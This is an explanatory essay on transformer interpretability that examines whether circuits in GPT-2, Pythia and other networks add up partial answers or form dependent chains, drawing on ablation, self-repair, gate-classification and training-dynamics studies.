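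Suppose other parts of the model give "the" a logit of 4, the name movers add 3 to "Mary", and another component adds 2 to every name.

| | Mary | John | the | Mary − John | Mary − the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the push towards names | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Without it | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The push towards names decides whether the model outputs "Mary" or "the", but the gap between the two names is 3 in both cases.

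GPT-2 Small gave Mary an average probability of 49%, with about half of the probability going to tokens other than the two names. If Mary and John had been the only candidates, a gap of 3.56 would have given her 97%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. Requiring the right name to beat every other token, not just the other name, would explain why this is so far below 99.3%, though the prompts may also have differed.

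Chughtai and colleagues accept that it is valid to ask only how the model chooses between the names. If GPT-2 Small also has components that promote names in general, these could form an additive solution together with the name movers, but the experiments on this circuit did not test for such components.

### Backup heads and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap between the names fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, because other heads took over the name movers' role. The researchers called the eight most important of these heads backup name movers. Four of them behaved much like name movers even before the ablation, while the other four behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

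Earlier steps were harder to replace. In a version of the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, removing the three name movers left a gap of 2.11, but removing the four S-inhibition heads left only 0.24. (The paper gives this version's starting gap as 2.62 in one place and about 3.10 in another, which does not affect the contrast.)

Two more heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, lower the logits of the names they attend to, including the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads protect the model from being confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the layer 10 head more fully. If earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. This behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact.

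The negative heads also help explain why the ablation had so little effect. Without the name movers, these heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower Mary's logit less. The negative head in layer 10 began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the compensation in a narrow task to this mechanism.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

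The name "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. On Wang and colleagues' sentences, the heads began copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that several heads can copy the name, and the earliest one to do so leaves a signal that it has been copied.

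### How self-repair distorts an ablation

Suppose a name mover widens Mary's lead by 3. A backup head adds nothing while the name mover is active, but adds 2.8 when the name mover is missing.

| Heads present | Mary's lead |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| Name mover only | 3 |
| Backup only | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0 |

Ablating both the name mover and the backup lowers the output by 3. Ablating only the name mover lowers it by 0.2, and ablating only the backup doesn't change it, so single ablations understate how much the two matter together. The interaction term is 3 − 3 − 2.8 + 0 = −2.8, close to the −3 of an OR of the same size.

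Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The drop in the logit therefore reflects only 40% of the head's direct contribution.

McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of compensation on 1,209 factual prompts, ablating one layer at a time. For attention layers in the middle of the network, the rest of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 2 would lower the logit by only 0.6. Part of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. The rest came from later MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.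 The MLPs' share grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of the compensation.

These mechanisms call for different interpretations of the same ablation. If a backup head takes over, the ablation understates the original head's contribution. But suppose a head adds 2 to the logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 1.4. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.6. That is the head's net effect in the intact model, and direct logit attribution overstates it as 2.

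Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on general text, in models from several families. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. So no fixed correction factor can recover a head's contribution from the effect of ablating it.

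Part of the repair happens without any component responding to the removal. As in the earlier calculations, removing a head usually reduces the scale that the final LayerNorm divides by, which amplifies everything else in the stream. This raises the right answer's logit more than its lead over other answers, because their logits rise too. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and its strongest rival has 8, a 2% amplification adds 0.2 to the right answer's logit but only 0.04 to the gap between them.

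Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They measured this only on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and they capped each value between 0% and 100% because the raw fractions were too erratic to average. They treat the figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1 and the model restores 0.6, of which LayerNorm supplies 0.3, then LayerNorm accounts for 30% of the contribution but half of the repair.

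A few neurons did much of the remaining repair in the last MLP layer. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. In a smaller Pythia model, the most helpful neurons differed widely between prompts.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the directions of the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later layer cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Non-adjacent layers showed no opposition on average. The opposition between neighbours isn't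 a coincidence, because when the team changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction.

GPT-2 did not show the pattern, and the team did not test Pythia, the main model in the work on factual recall. Where the pattern exists, the layers' outputs still sum, but they are not independent of each other.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues classified connections by these forms of dependence. A connection runs from a sender, such as an attention head, to a receiver, such as a later head or the output. In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all its senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the receiver's response is the sum of what its senders supply.

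In a small model that illustrates the gates, two senders, $A_1$ and $A_2$, feed one receiver. In the AND and OR gates, each sender supplies 1. In the ADDER gate, $A_1$ supplies 1 and $A_2$ supplies 1.5. For a total input $x$, the receiver computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ for AND, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ for OR and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for ADDER.

| Gate | Both active | Only $A_1$ | Only $A_2$ | Neither | Effect of corrupting one | Effect of restoring one |
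|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 or −1.5 | +1 or +1.5 |

Most methods for finding circuits start from a clean run and corrupt one connection at a time. This reveals both senders of an AND gate, because corrupting either one turns the gate off. It misses the senders of an OR gate, because the gate stays on as long as one of them is intact. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one connection at a time reveals the senders of an OR gate but misses those of an AND gate, because a single sender can activate only the OR gate. An ADDER gate's output changes in both cases.

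Some methods that corrupt a clean run still find part of an OR gate. A greedy search, for example, removes each connection that seems unimportant before testing the next. It removes the first sender it tests, which makes the second essential, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of the search.

Chen and colleagues ran both procedures and labeled a connection AND if only corrupting revealed it, OR if only restoring did, and ADDER if both did. They checked the labels on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

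Combining the procedures also made the circuits more complete, since removing the combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing one found by corruption alone. But the combined circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better when run by themselves. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

### What the gates connect

On the name-completion task, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. Induction heads, for example, needed both duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

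ADDER gates often included MLP outputs and combined results from shallow and deep layers. They generally spanned the longest distances, while OR gates spanned the shortest. One would expect long connections, which skip the layers in between, if a model adds up results that took different numbers of steps. The circuit as a whole can still be deep. For example, one ADDER gate feeds a name mover with outputs from functions ranging from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads themselves depend on the duplicate-token heads.

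The share of each gate type depended heavily on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. A method that estimates effects from gradients found far fewer OR connections. A method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections and few AND or OR connections. Chen and colleagues explain this last result by noting that the method ranks connections individually. If an AND gate with two senders has an effect of 0.8, they credit each connection with only 0.4, so the method is more likely to drop it.

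ADDER gates contributed most to the output across the tasks and methods, while AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. Chen and colleagues call ADDER gates the primary framework of the circuit. But the classification makes this result more likely, because a connection must pass both tests to count as ADDER, and connections with large effects are the most likely to pass both.

A circuit also needs much more than an ADDER gate to count as an additive solution. Chen and colleagues' definition allows an ADDER gate to have a single sender, so one link in a chain can qualify. One of the ADDER gates they found connects the three name movers to the output, although these heads all do the same job. Direct connections to the output would tend to look like ADDER gates in any transformer, because the logits are a sum, apart from the final normalisation.

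### Whether three types are enough

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of the three gates, but real connections can fall between them. Suppose two senders each supply 1 and the receiver computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. Its output is 1.5 with both senders, 0.5 with one and 0 with neither. Corrupting one sender when both are intact lowers the output by 1, while restoring one when both are corrupted raises it by 0.5. The connection therefore counts as an ADDER gate if both procedures use a detection threshold of 0.4, but as an AND gate if they use 0.7. The interaction term is 0.5 in either case and describes the connection without assigning it to a gate.

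XOR fits even less well. Its output is 0 with both senders active, 1 with only one active, and 0 with neither. Corrupting one sender changes the output by 1, and so does restoring one. The comparison would therefore label XOR as ADDER, even though no sum of separate effects can produce XOR. Removing both senders would reveal the error, because the output would return to 0.

That additional test has its own weakness as evidence for a sum. Chen and colleagues measured changes in the output with KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so two connections that each shift the logits in the same way would produce about four times the divergence of one. A larger effect from removing two connections is consistent with addition but doesn't establish that the logit contributions add.

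True ADDER connections can also get the wrong label if one test is stricter than the other. In the small model's ADDER gate, the senders supply 1 and 1.5. Suppose the corruption test counts any effect above 0.8, but the restoration test counts only effects above 1.2. The weaker sender then passes only the corruption test, so its connection is labeled AND. With the thresholds reversed, it is labeled OR.

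Chen and colleagues kept the circuit found by corruption at 100 connections and varied the circuit found by restoration from 60 to 140. When the restoration circuit was much smaller, many ADDER connections were misclassified as AND, and when it was much larger, many as OR. Errors were acceptably low when the two circuits were about the same size, so the team used similar sizes throughout.

This choice affects the share of each gate. The AND connections are those found only by corruption, and the OR connections are those found only by restoration. If the two circuits are the same size, they must yield equal numbers of AND and OR connections, whatever the model contains. This may partly explain why greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the two.

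## What removing layers and components shows

Each case so far concerns one task, and usually one circuit that researchers chose to study. A network could use sums inside many such circuits and still work as a long chain overall. To study whole networks, researchers have removed and reordered layers, and ablated hundreds or thousands of components at once. If a network is a single long chain, removing any part should make it fail, whereas a sum of many short computations should get worse gradually.

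### Unfolding a network into paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers built from blocks. As in a transformer, each block adds its output to a running sum, so $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. With three blocks, repeated substitution gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

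The input can pass through each block or skip it. There are therefore $2^n$ paths through $n$ blocks, which makes eight for three blocks.

| Path length | Blocks on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 |
| 1 | 1; 2; 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

If each block only multiplied its input by a number $a_i$, the output would be $(1+a_1)(1+a_2)(1+a_3)\,y_0$. This expands into eight terms, one for each path. Real blocks are non-linear, so their paths don't have separate outputs. Suppose block 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and $y_0$ and $f_1(y_0)$ are both 1. Block 2 then receives 2 and outputs 1, but it would output 0 if it received either input alone. The path through block 2 alone and the path through blocks 1 and 2 produce this output only together, so their interaction term is 1. The network's output is still exactly the sum of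 four terms, the input and the three blocks' outputs.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) assigns every part of a vision transformer's output to some path through the network. Much of the output came through the attention heads at a middle block, but most of it bypassed them at blocks 1 and 10.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, but deleting a block that reduces the image's resolution had a modest effect. In VGG, an older design in which data cannot skip a layer, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance.

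Deleting more blocks increased the error smoothly, from about 6% in the full network to about 20% after 10 deletions, and performance dropped severely after 20 deletions. The error also rose smoothly when the team swapped random pairs of blocks, even though this put some late transformations before early ones.

Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million). Long paths are the most likely to disappear. After $d$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that remain is

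$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}.$$

With ten deletions, this gives 34% of paths through five blocks, 10% of those through ten and 0.04% of those through 27.

Short paths also supply most of the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. More than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient shrinks exponentially with each block it passes through. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along sampled paths of each length and multiplied it by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. The researchers then trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active at each step, which gave paths of about this length. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

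Multiplying by the number of paths assumes that their gradients all point the same way. If the gradients partly cancel, the medium-length paths lose more because there are more of them, so the short paths' share could be even larger. The gradient shows which paths drive learning, but it doesn't measure how much each path contributes to the trained network's answer.

### Why gradual damage doesn't prove independence

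An ensemble averages its models' predictions or takes a vote among them, and its accuracy falls gradually as models are removed. Residual networks behave similarly when they lose blocks, although Veit and colleagues note that they are "not strict ensembles". Each of the 54 blocks lies on half of all the paths, so the paths can't be fully independent.

A chain of dependent steps can also give nearly the same result when steps are deleted or reordered. Suppose a network has to estimate the number 64, starting from 0, and each of six blocks adds half of the remaining gap. The blocks add 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the final estimate is 63. Removing any one block changes the estimate to 62, and reordering the blocks has no effect. But each block's output depends on all the earlier ones. If the first block is missing, the second adds 32 instead of 16.

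*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposes that the blocks within a stage successively refine the same representation. That would explain why deleting a single block usually does little harm. It would also explain why deleting a block that reduces the resolution does more harm, if such a block starts a new stage.

Depth may also add little on an easy task. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version had an error of 7.37%. The task evidently doesn't need 110 successive layers, but these results don't show how the 110-layer network solves it.

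### How language models use their layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten maths word problems, and measured how much each skip changed the outputs of later layers. Layers in the first half strongly influenced later ones. Layers in the second half had little influence on each other but mattered about as much as those in the first half for predicting the next token.

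The second half of the model resembles an additive readout, with layers that contribute to the answer largely independently. The second half also had little effect on later tokens, so it did not seem to prepare results for reuse. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to intermediate residual streams, showed that the prediction began to approach the final one near the middle of the model. Layers in the first half may build on one another, so an additive second half does not necessarily make the whole computation shallow.

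Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use later layers. Their depth score averages the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

The score did not increase with the number of facts a question required or with the difficulty of a maths problem, across 20 examples per level. This is weak evidence against composition, because extra steps can fit between existing ones without raising the score. For example, two equally important steps in layers 10 and 20 give a score of 15, and so do three in layers 10, 15 and 20. The Dallas question also showed that some two-step circuits exist.

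A more direct test on single examples in Llama 3.1 8B erased the information at one token from a chosen layer onwards. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the problem in order, the numbers for later steps should have mattered into later layers.

Larger models don't seem to add new kinds of steps either. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that the ratio of effective to total depth stays stable as models grow, and that early layers compose features while later ones make minor refinements. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports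 a similar division between early and late layers in 26 protein models.

Training can change this pattern. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), GPT-2 and Pythia models also adapted their use of depth to the difficulty of a relational reasoning task. The effect was strongest when fine-tuning did not have to preserve their general language ability.

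"Refinement" can also involve more than small corrections. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that early layers mostly favour common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. *Write Back the $\Delta$* (2026) cites work in which some models tolerated losing up to half of their deeper layers, but cautions that a layer with a small contribution can still compute useful information.

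### Averaging over similar layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations for why deeper language models do better. Each layer might build a new level of abstraction, the layers might take ever smaller steps along a smooth path, or they might make similar estimates whose errors average out.

If each of $\ell$ layers supplies $1/\ell$ of the required change, with an independent error of the same order, averaging shrinks the total error as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should shrink as $1/\ell$. In about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models, this part shrank as $1/\ell^{1.2 \pm 0.3}$.

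Small networks that learned a smooth transformation had an exponent near 1 until they had trained enough, when it reached 3. The exponent alone therefore can't distinguish averaging from smooth steps in an incompletely trained model. Liu and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers' updates were only weakly correlated, which favours averaging. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers changed the residual stream by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens.

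A group of layers may still build on the output of an earlier group. When Pythia-12b completed "The Space Needle is in downtown", one group of layers retrieved information about the landmark, and a later group extracted "Seattle". Liu and colleagues suggest that similar layers within each group average their errors, while different groups perform different steps.

Averaging alone would not produce the additive motif, because layers that estimate the same thing with different errors are more like noisy copies of one component than different kinds of component.

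### Predicting the effect of many ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested additivity more directly. They gave each component $i$ a weight $w_i$ for one input and predicted the output after ablating a set $C'$ as

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i.$$

To find the weights, they zeroed random sets of components, recorded how far the right answer's score was above the highest-scoring wrong answer's, and fitted a linear regression to the results. They then compared its predictions with the measured effects of zeroing new random sets. The components were convolution filters in the image models and rows of weight matrices, or groups of ten such rows, in the language models.

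| Model | Task | Components | Share ablated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 images | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | Short stories | 64,512 | 1% | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 | Short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | Short stories | 64,512 | 5% | 0.83 |
| Phi-2 | Yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 1% | 0.66 |
| Phi-2 | Yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 0.66 |
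| Phi-2 | Yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 5% | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.85 means that a linear prediction accounts for about 72% of the variation, and one of 0.65 means about 42%. Some of the rest may come from errors in the estimated weights rather than from interaction. For Phi-2, the team fitted more than 55,000 weights to 100,000 ablations.

Weights from ablating one component at a time did much worse. In ResNet-50, their sums had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual outputs. A single ablation measures a component's effect with everything else intact, whereas the regression averages its effect over cases where other components are also missing. The regression can therefore give weight to both a component and its backup, while single ablations miss this because of self-repair.

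The fitted sums are good enough to guide changes to a model. Shah and colleagues cut ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% by ablating eight of its filters, while preserving its overall accuracy.

### How a chain can look additive

A good linear fit doesn't show that the components work separately. Consider a chain that outputs 1 if every step is intact and 0 otherwise. With two steps, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 if a step is missing, the output is

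$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2) = 1 - r_1 - r_2 + r_1 r_2.$$

The first three terms are additive. The last term matters only when both steps are missing, which happens in 0.25% of cases if each is independently missing 5% of the time. The table gives the correlation between the chain's output and the best linear prediction when every step has the same independent chance of removal.

| Chance of removing each step | Two-step chain | Ten-step chain |
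|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.10 |

Even a ten-step chain in which every step is essential has a correlation of 0.89 when 5% of components are removed, higher than GPT-2's at the same share. Removing more components would expose the interactions better, but Shah and colleagues kept the share small because a heavily damaged model may no longer represent the original. They also acknowledge that the linear form is a simplification and that zeroing a component's weights puts the network into unusual states.

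### Interactions between attention heads

Choosing heads at random can also hide interactions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on completing sentences with the right name. Ablating a random set of heads together had roughly the same effect as the sum of ablating each one separately. The three name mover heads also looked additive, because their separate effects added up to 0.30 and their joint effect was 0.28, but this was only because backup heads took over in both cases. When the ablated set included the backup heads, the effects were strongly non-additive.

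On the same task, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured the interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine heads that detect repeated names. In all 36 pairs, each head had less effect when the other was missing, as expected for heads in a chain. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost no interaction with the name movers. The strong interaction in *Conditional Co-Ablation* may therefore come from the other backup heads, or from that paper's different way of measuring interaction.

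Some heads matter mainly in combination with others. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined all 45 pairs among ten heads from this circuit. Three heads had little measured effect when ablated alone but made a clear contribution in pairs. The strongest cooperation was between induction and S-inhibition heads.

Interactions also appear in larger models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) removed different sets of attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded its accuracy on history questions. Fitting a model with interactions to these results led to better choices of which heads to keep than fitting a linear one. Interactions accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

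Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, so any interaction between them must arise later, for example in a component that depends on both outputs. An apparent interaction may also come from measuring accuracy, which can make a plain sum look like an AND gate.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) ablates components separately and together, which avoids the limits of a fitted model. It reports clear interactions between an attention head and an MLP layer in three cases from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but finds no rule that predicts whether an interaction is positive or negative.

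Testing every pair of components can still miss an effect that needs three. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) raises this limitation for models that classify particle jets. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a full causal account would require testing every subset of components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small alone, that would take $2^{144}$ runs, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

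## Why training might favour shallow circuits that add up

If language models do tend to solve tasks by adding up partial answers, something in their design or training should explain it. Chughtai and colleagues say they don't explain the preference, but they offer two suggestions. The first is that several simple circuits may be easier for a model than one complicated circuit, because they need fewer steps of composition. The second is that giving wrong answers a little support does little harm, because of the softmax. Two more arguments come from the transformer's design and the way gradients work. Together, these arguments support shallow circuits better than they support circuits that add up.

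### What the residual stream makes easy

A transformer needs no extra machinery to combine ten partial answers, because the residual stream sums them anyway.

But a chain needs no extra machinery either, because later layers can read the same stream as easily as the unembedding matrix can.

A component that adds to the logits has to write in directions that the unembedding matrix reads, and every training example helps to train that matrix. In a chain, a component's output is useful only if a particular later component has learned to read it. Any advantage for adding therefore comes from how training finds the weights rather than from what the architecture allows.

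### Fewer steps

Adding partial answers may save steps of composition, but not in every task, since no sum of separate effects can compute XOR.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out which tasks a certain kind of model can solve by adding. Each input consists of parts, such as a colour and a shape. The model turns these into a fixed internal representation, and training changes only the final weights that read it. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that such a model's output is always a sum,

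$$f(z) = \sum_S f_S(z_S),$$

where $S$ runs over the parts, and combinations of parts, that the input shares with some training example. The function $f_S$ gives each such combination a value. With two parts, the output on a training example is $f_1 + f_2 + f_{12}$, and the last term lets the model memorise anything. On a new pair that term drops out, which leaves $f_1 + f_2$.

The model can therefore learn from examples to add new pairs of numbers, but it can't learn to tell which items belong together. Suppose A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another, and training shows that A matches B and B matches C. Matching follows the XOR pattern across the two groups, so the model can memorise the pairs it has seen but can't work out in general which new pairs match.

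Sums over combinations of parts can do more than sums over single parts. In another task, the context determines whether colour or shape decides the answer. The model can handle a new pairing of colour and shape if it has seen each of them in that context before. If colour matters in context 1, the value for "context 1 and red" gives the answer, and the value for context 1 and the shape is zero.

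Even where a sum is enough, the model may not find the right one. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this can happen. In a memorisation leak, the model learns part of each total (say, 10%) as a property of the particular pair, and loses that part on new pairs. In a shortcut bias, the model relies on a more prominent combination that is only partly predictive and memorises the exceptions.

These models add because they are limited to adding, not because training favours it. The theorem also applies to neural networks whose internal representations barely change during training, which happens when the networks are very wide or start with large weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that networks whose representations do change can solve the matching task. Small starting weights and the cross-entropy loss, which language models use, both encourage such changes, so the theorem probably does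 not apply to language models.

A task that seems to need many steps may also have a shallow solution that isn't additive. Suppose a text describes 1,000 shuffles of three cups. Following them in order takes 1,000 dependent steps. But two successive shuffles have the same effect as some single shuffle, so a network could merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, keep merging the results the same way, and finish in 10 rounds. This solution isn't additive because each round needs the results of the one before.

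If the text instead describes people who each flip a light switch or leave it alone, the network can count the flips and check whether the count is odd, which takes only one sum and one non-linear step. This shortcut may not work beyond the training data, though. A network that has learned which counts up to 1,000 are odd could still get 1,001 wrong.

### The cost of supporting wrong answers

A subject head that promotes both Italy and Rome gives some support to a wrong answer. Chughtai and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because training pushes models towards large logits.

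How large a lead the right answer needs depends on how many wrong answers share the support. If $k$ wrong answers all trail the right one by $L$, the right answer's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-L}}.$$

| Number of wrong answers | Lead needed for a probability of 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 |

Once the correct answer's logit is far ahead, training does little to remove stray support for wrong answers. The loss pushes each wrong answer's logit down with a strength equal to that answer's probability. If 100 wrong answers equally split a total probability of 1%, the push on each is only 0.0001.

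The leads in Pythia-2.8b were often too small for this, since the right answer's average probability ranged from about 0.20 to 0.60 across relations. Some of the remaining probability will have gone to unrelated words, but wrong answers clearly still increased the loss. Ordinary text also often allows several reasonable next words. If the right prediction is 70% for one word and 30% for another, their logits should differ by 0.85, and scaling up all the logits would make the prediction worse.

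The softmax argument also explains only why training might permit an additive solution, not why it would favour one. A chain that promotes Italy alone gives no support to wrong answers, so it avoids the penalty for doing so.

### Sums start learning sooner than products

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, given the current values of all the other weights. This makes parts that add easier to start learning than parts that depend on one another. Let $y$ be the target output, and let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of two components. If their outputs add, the error and the training signal for $u$ are

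$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - u - v)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial E}{\partial u} = y - u - v.$$

With $v = 0$, the signal is $y - u$, so $u$ can learn before $v$ does anything useful. In a chain, $u$ could be how strongly the first component writes a record and $v$ how strongly the second responds to it. Their effects then multiply:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - uv)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial E}{\partial u} = v\,(y - uv).$$

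With $v = 0$, there is no signal for $u$, whatever the error. If both start at zero, neither ever changes.

Real networks start with small random weights, so the signal is weak but not zero. The table shows how long training takes when $y = 1$, every strength starts at 0.01, and each strength changes at a rate equal to its signal.

| Output | Time to reach 5% of the target | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
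| $u + v$ | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| $uv$ | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| $uvw$ | 97 | 100 |

The sum improves fastest at the start, while the product of three parts hardly improves for 97 units of time and then makes almost all its progress in the next three. As each part of the product grows, it strengthens the training signal for the others, so learning speeds up until the error is nearly gone, giving an S-shaped learning curve. Small transformers that learn to combine two facts in a prompt show a similar long plateau followed by a sudden change.

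The length of the plateau depends heavily on the starting weights. If the three strengths start at 0.1, the product reaches 95% after about 10 units of time instead of 100. A wide network also has many random components, and some of them will match a little by chance.

Other examples can also train part of a chain. Many examples besides questions about state capitals teach a model that Dallas is in Texas. If those examples have already brought $u$ to 1, the error on the capital questions is $(y - v)^2/2$, and training fits $v$ as easily as it would in a sum.

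The components of an additive solution also contain products. To promote "Italy", a subject head must attend to "Colosseum" and copy the right information from it, which requires its query, key, value and output matrices to work together. Gradients therefore favour computations with few parts that depend on each other, whether or not the results are then added up.

### When one component learns enough

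Although separate components can start learning without each other, they can also stop each other from learning. The components $u$ and $v$ receive the same signal, $y - u - v$, which disappears when their sum reaches $y$. If both start from zero and $u$ learns ten times as fast as $v$, $u$ ends at $0.91y$ and $v$ at $0.09y$, even though $v$ could have learned the whole task by itself.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some. Once the network recognises the class from the common feature, it gets too little signal to learn the rarer one properly.

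*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units that separates two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap that a straight line fits through. The network then uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

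The paper also proves that strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features whose learning is coupled, and a very wide network whose representations barely change.

A different penalty solved the problem in the example. Instead of penalising large weights, it penalises large logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^2.$$

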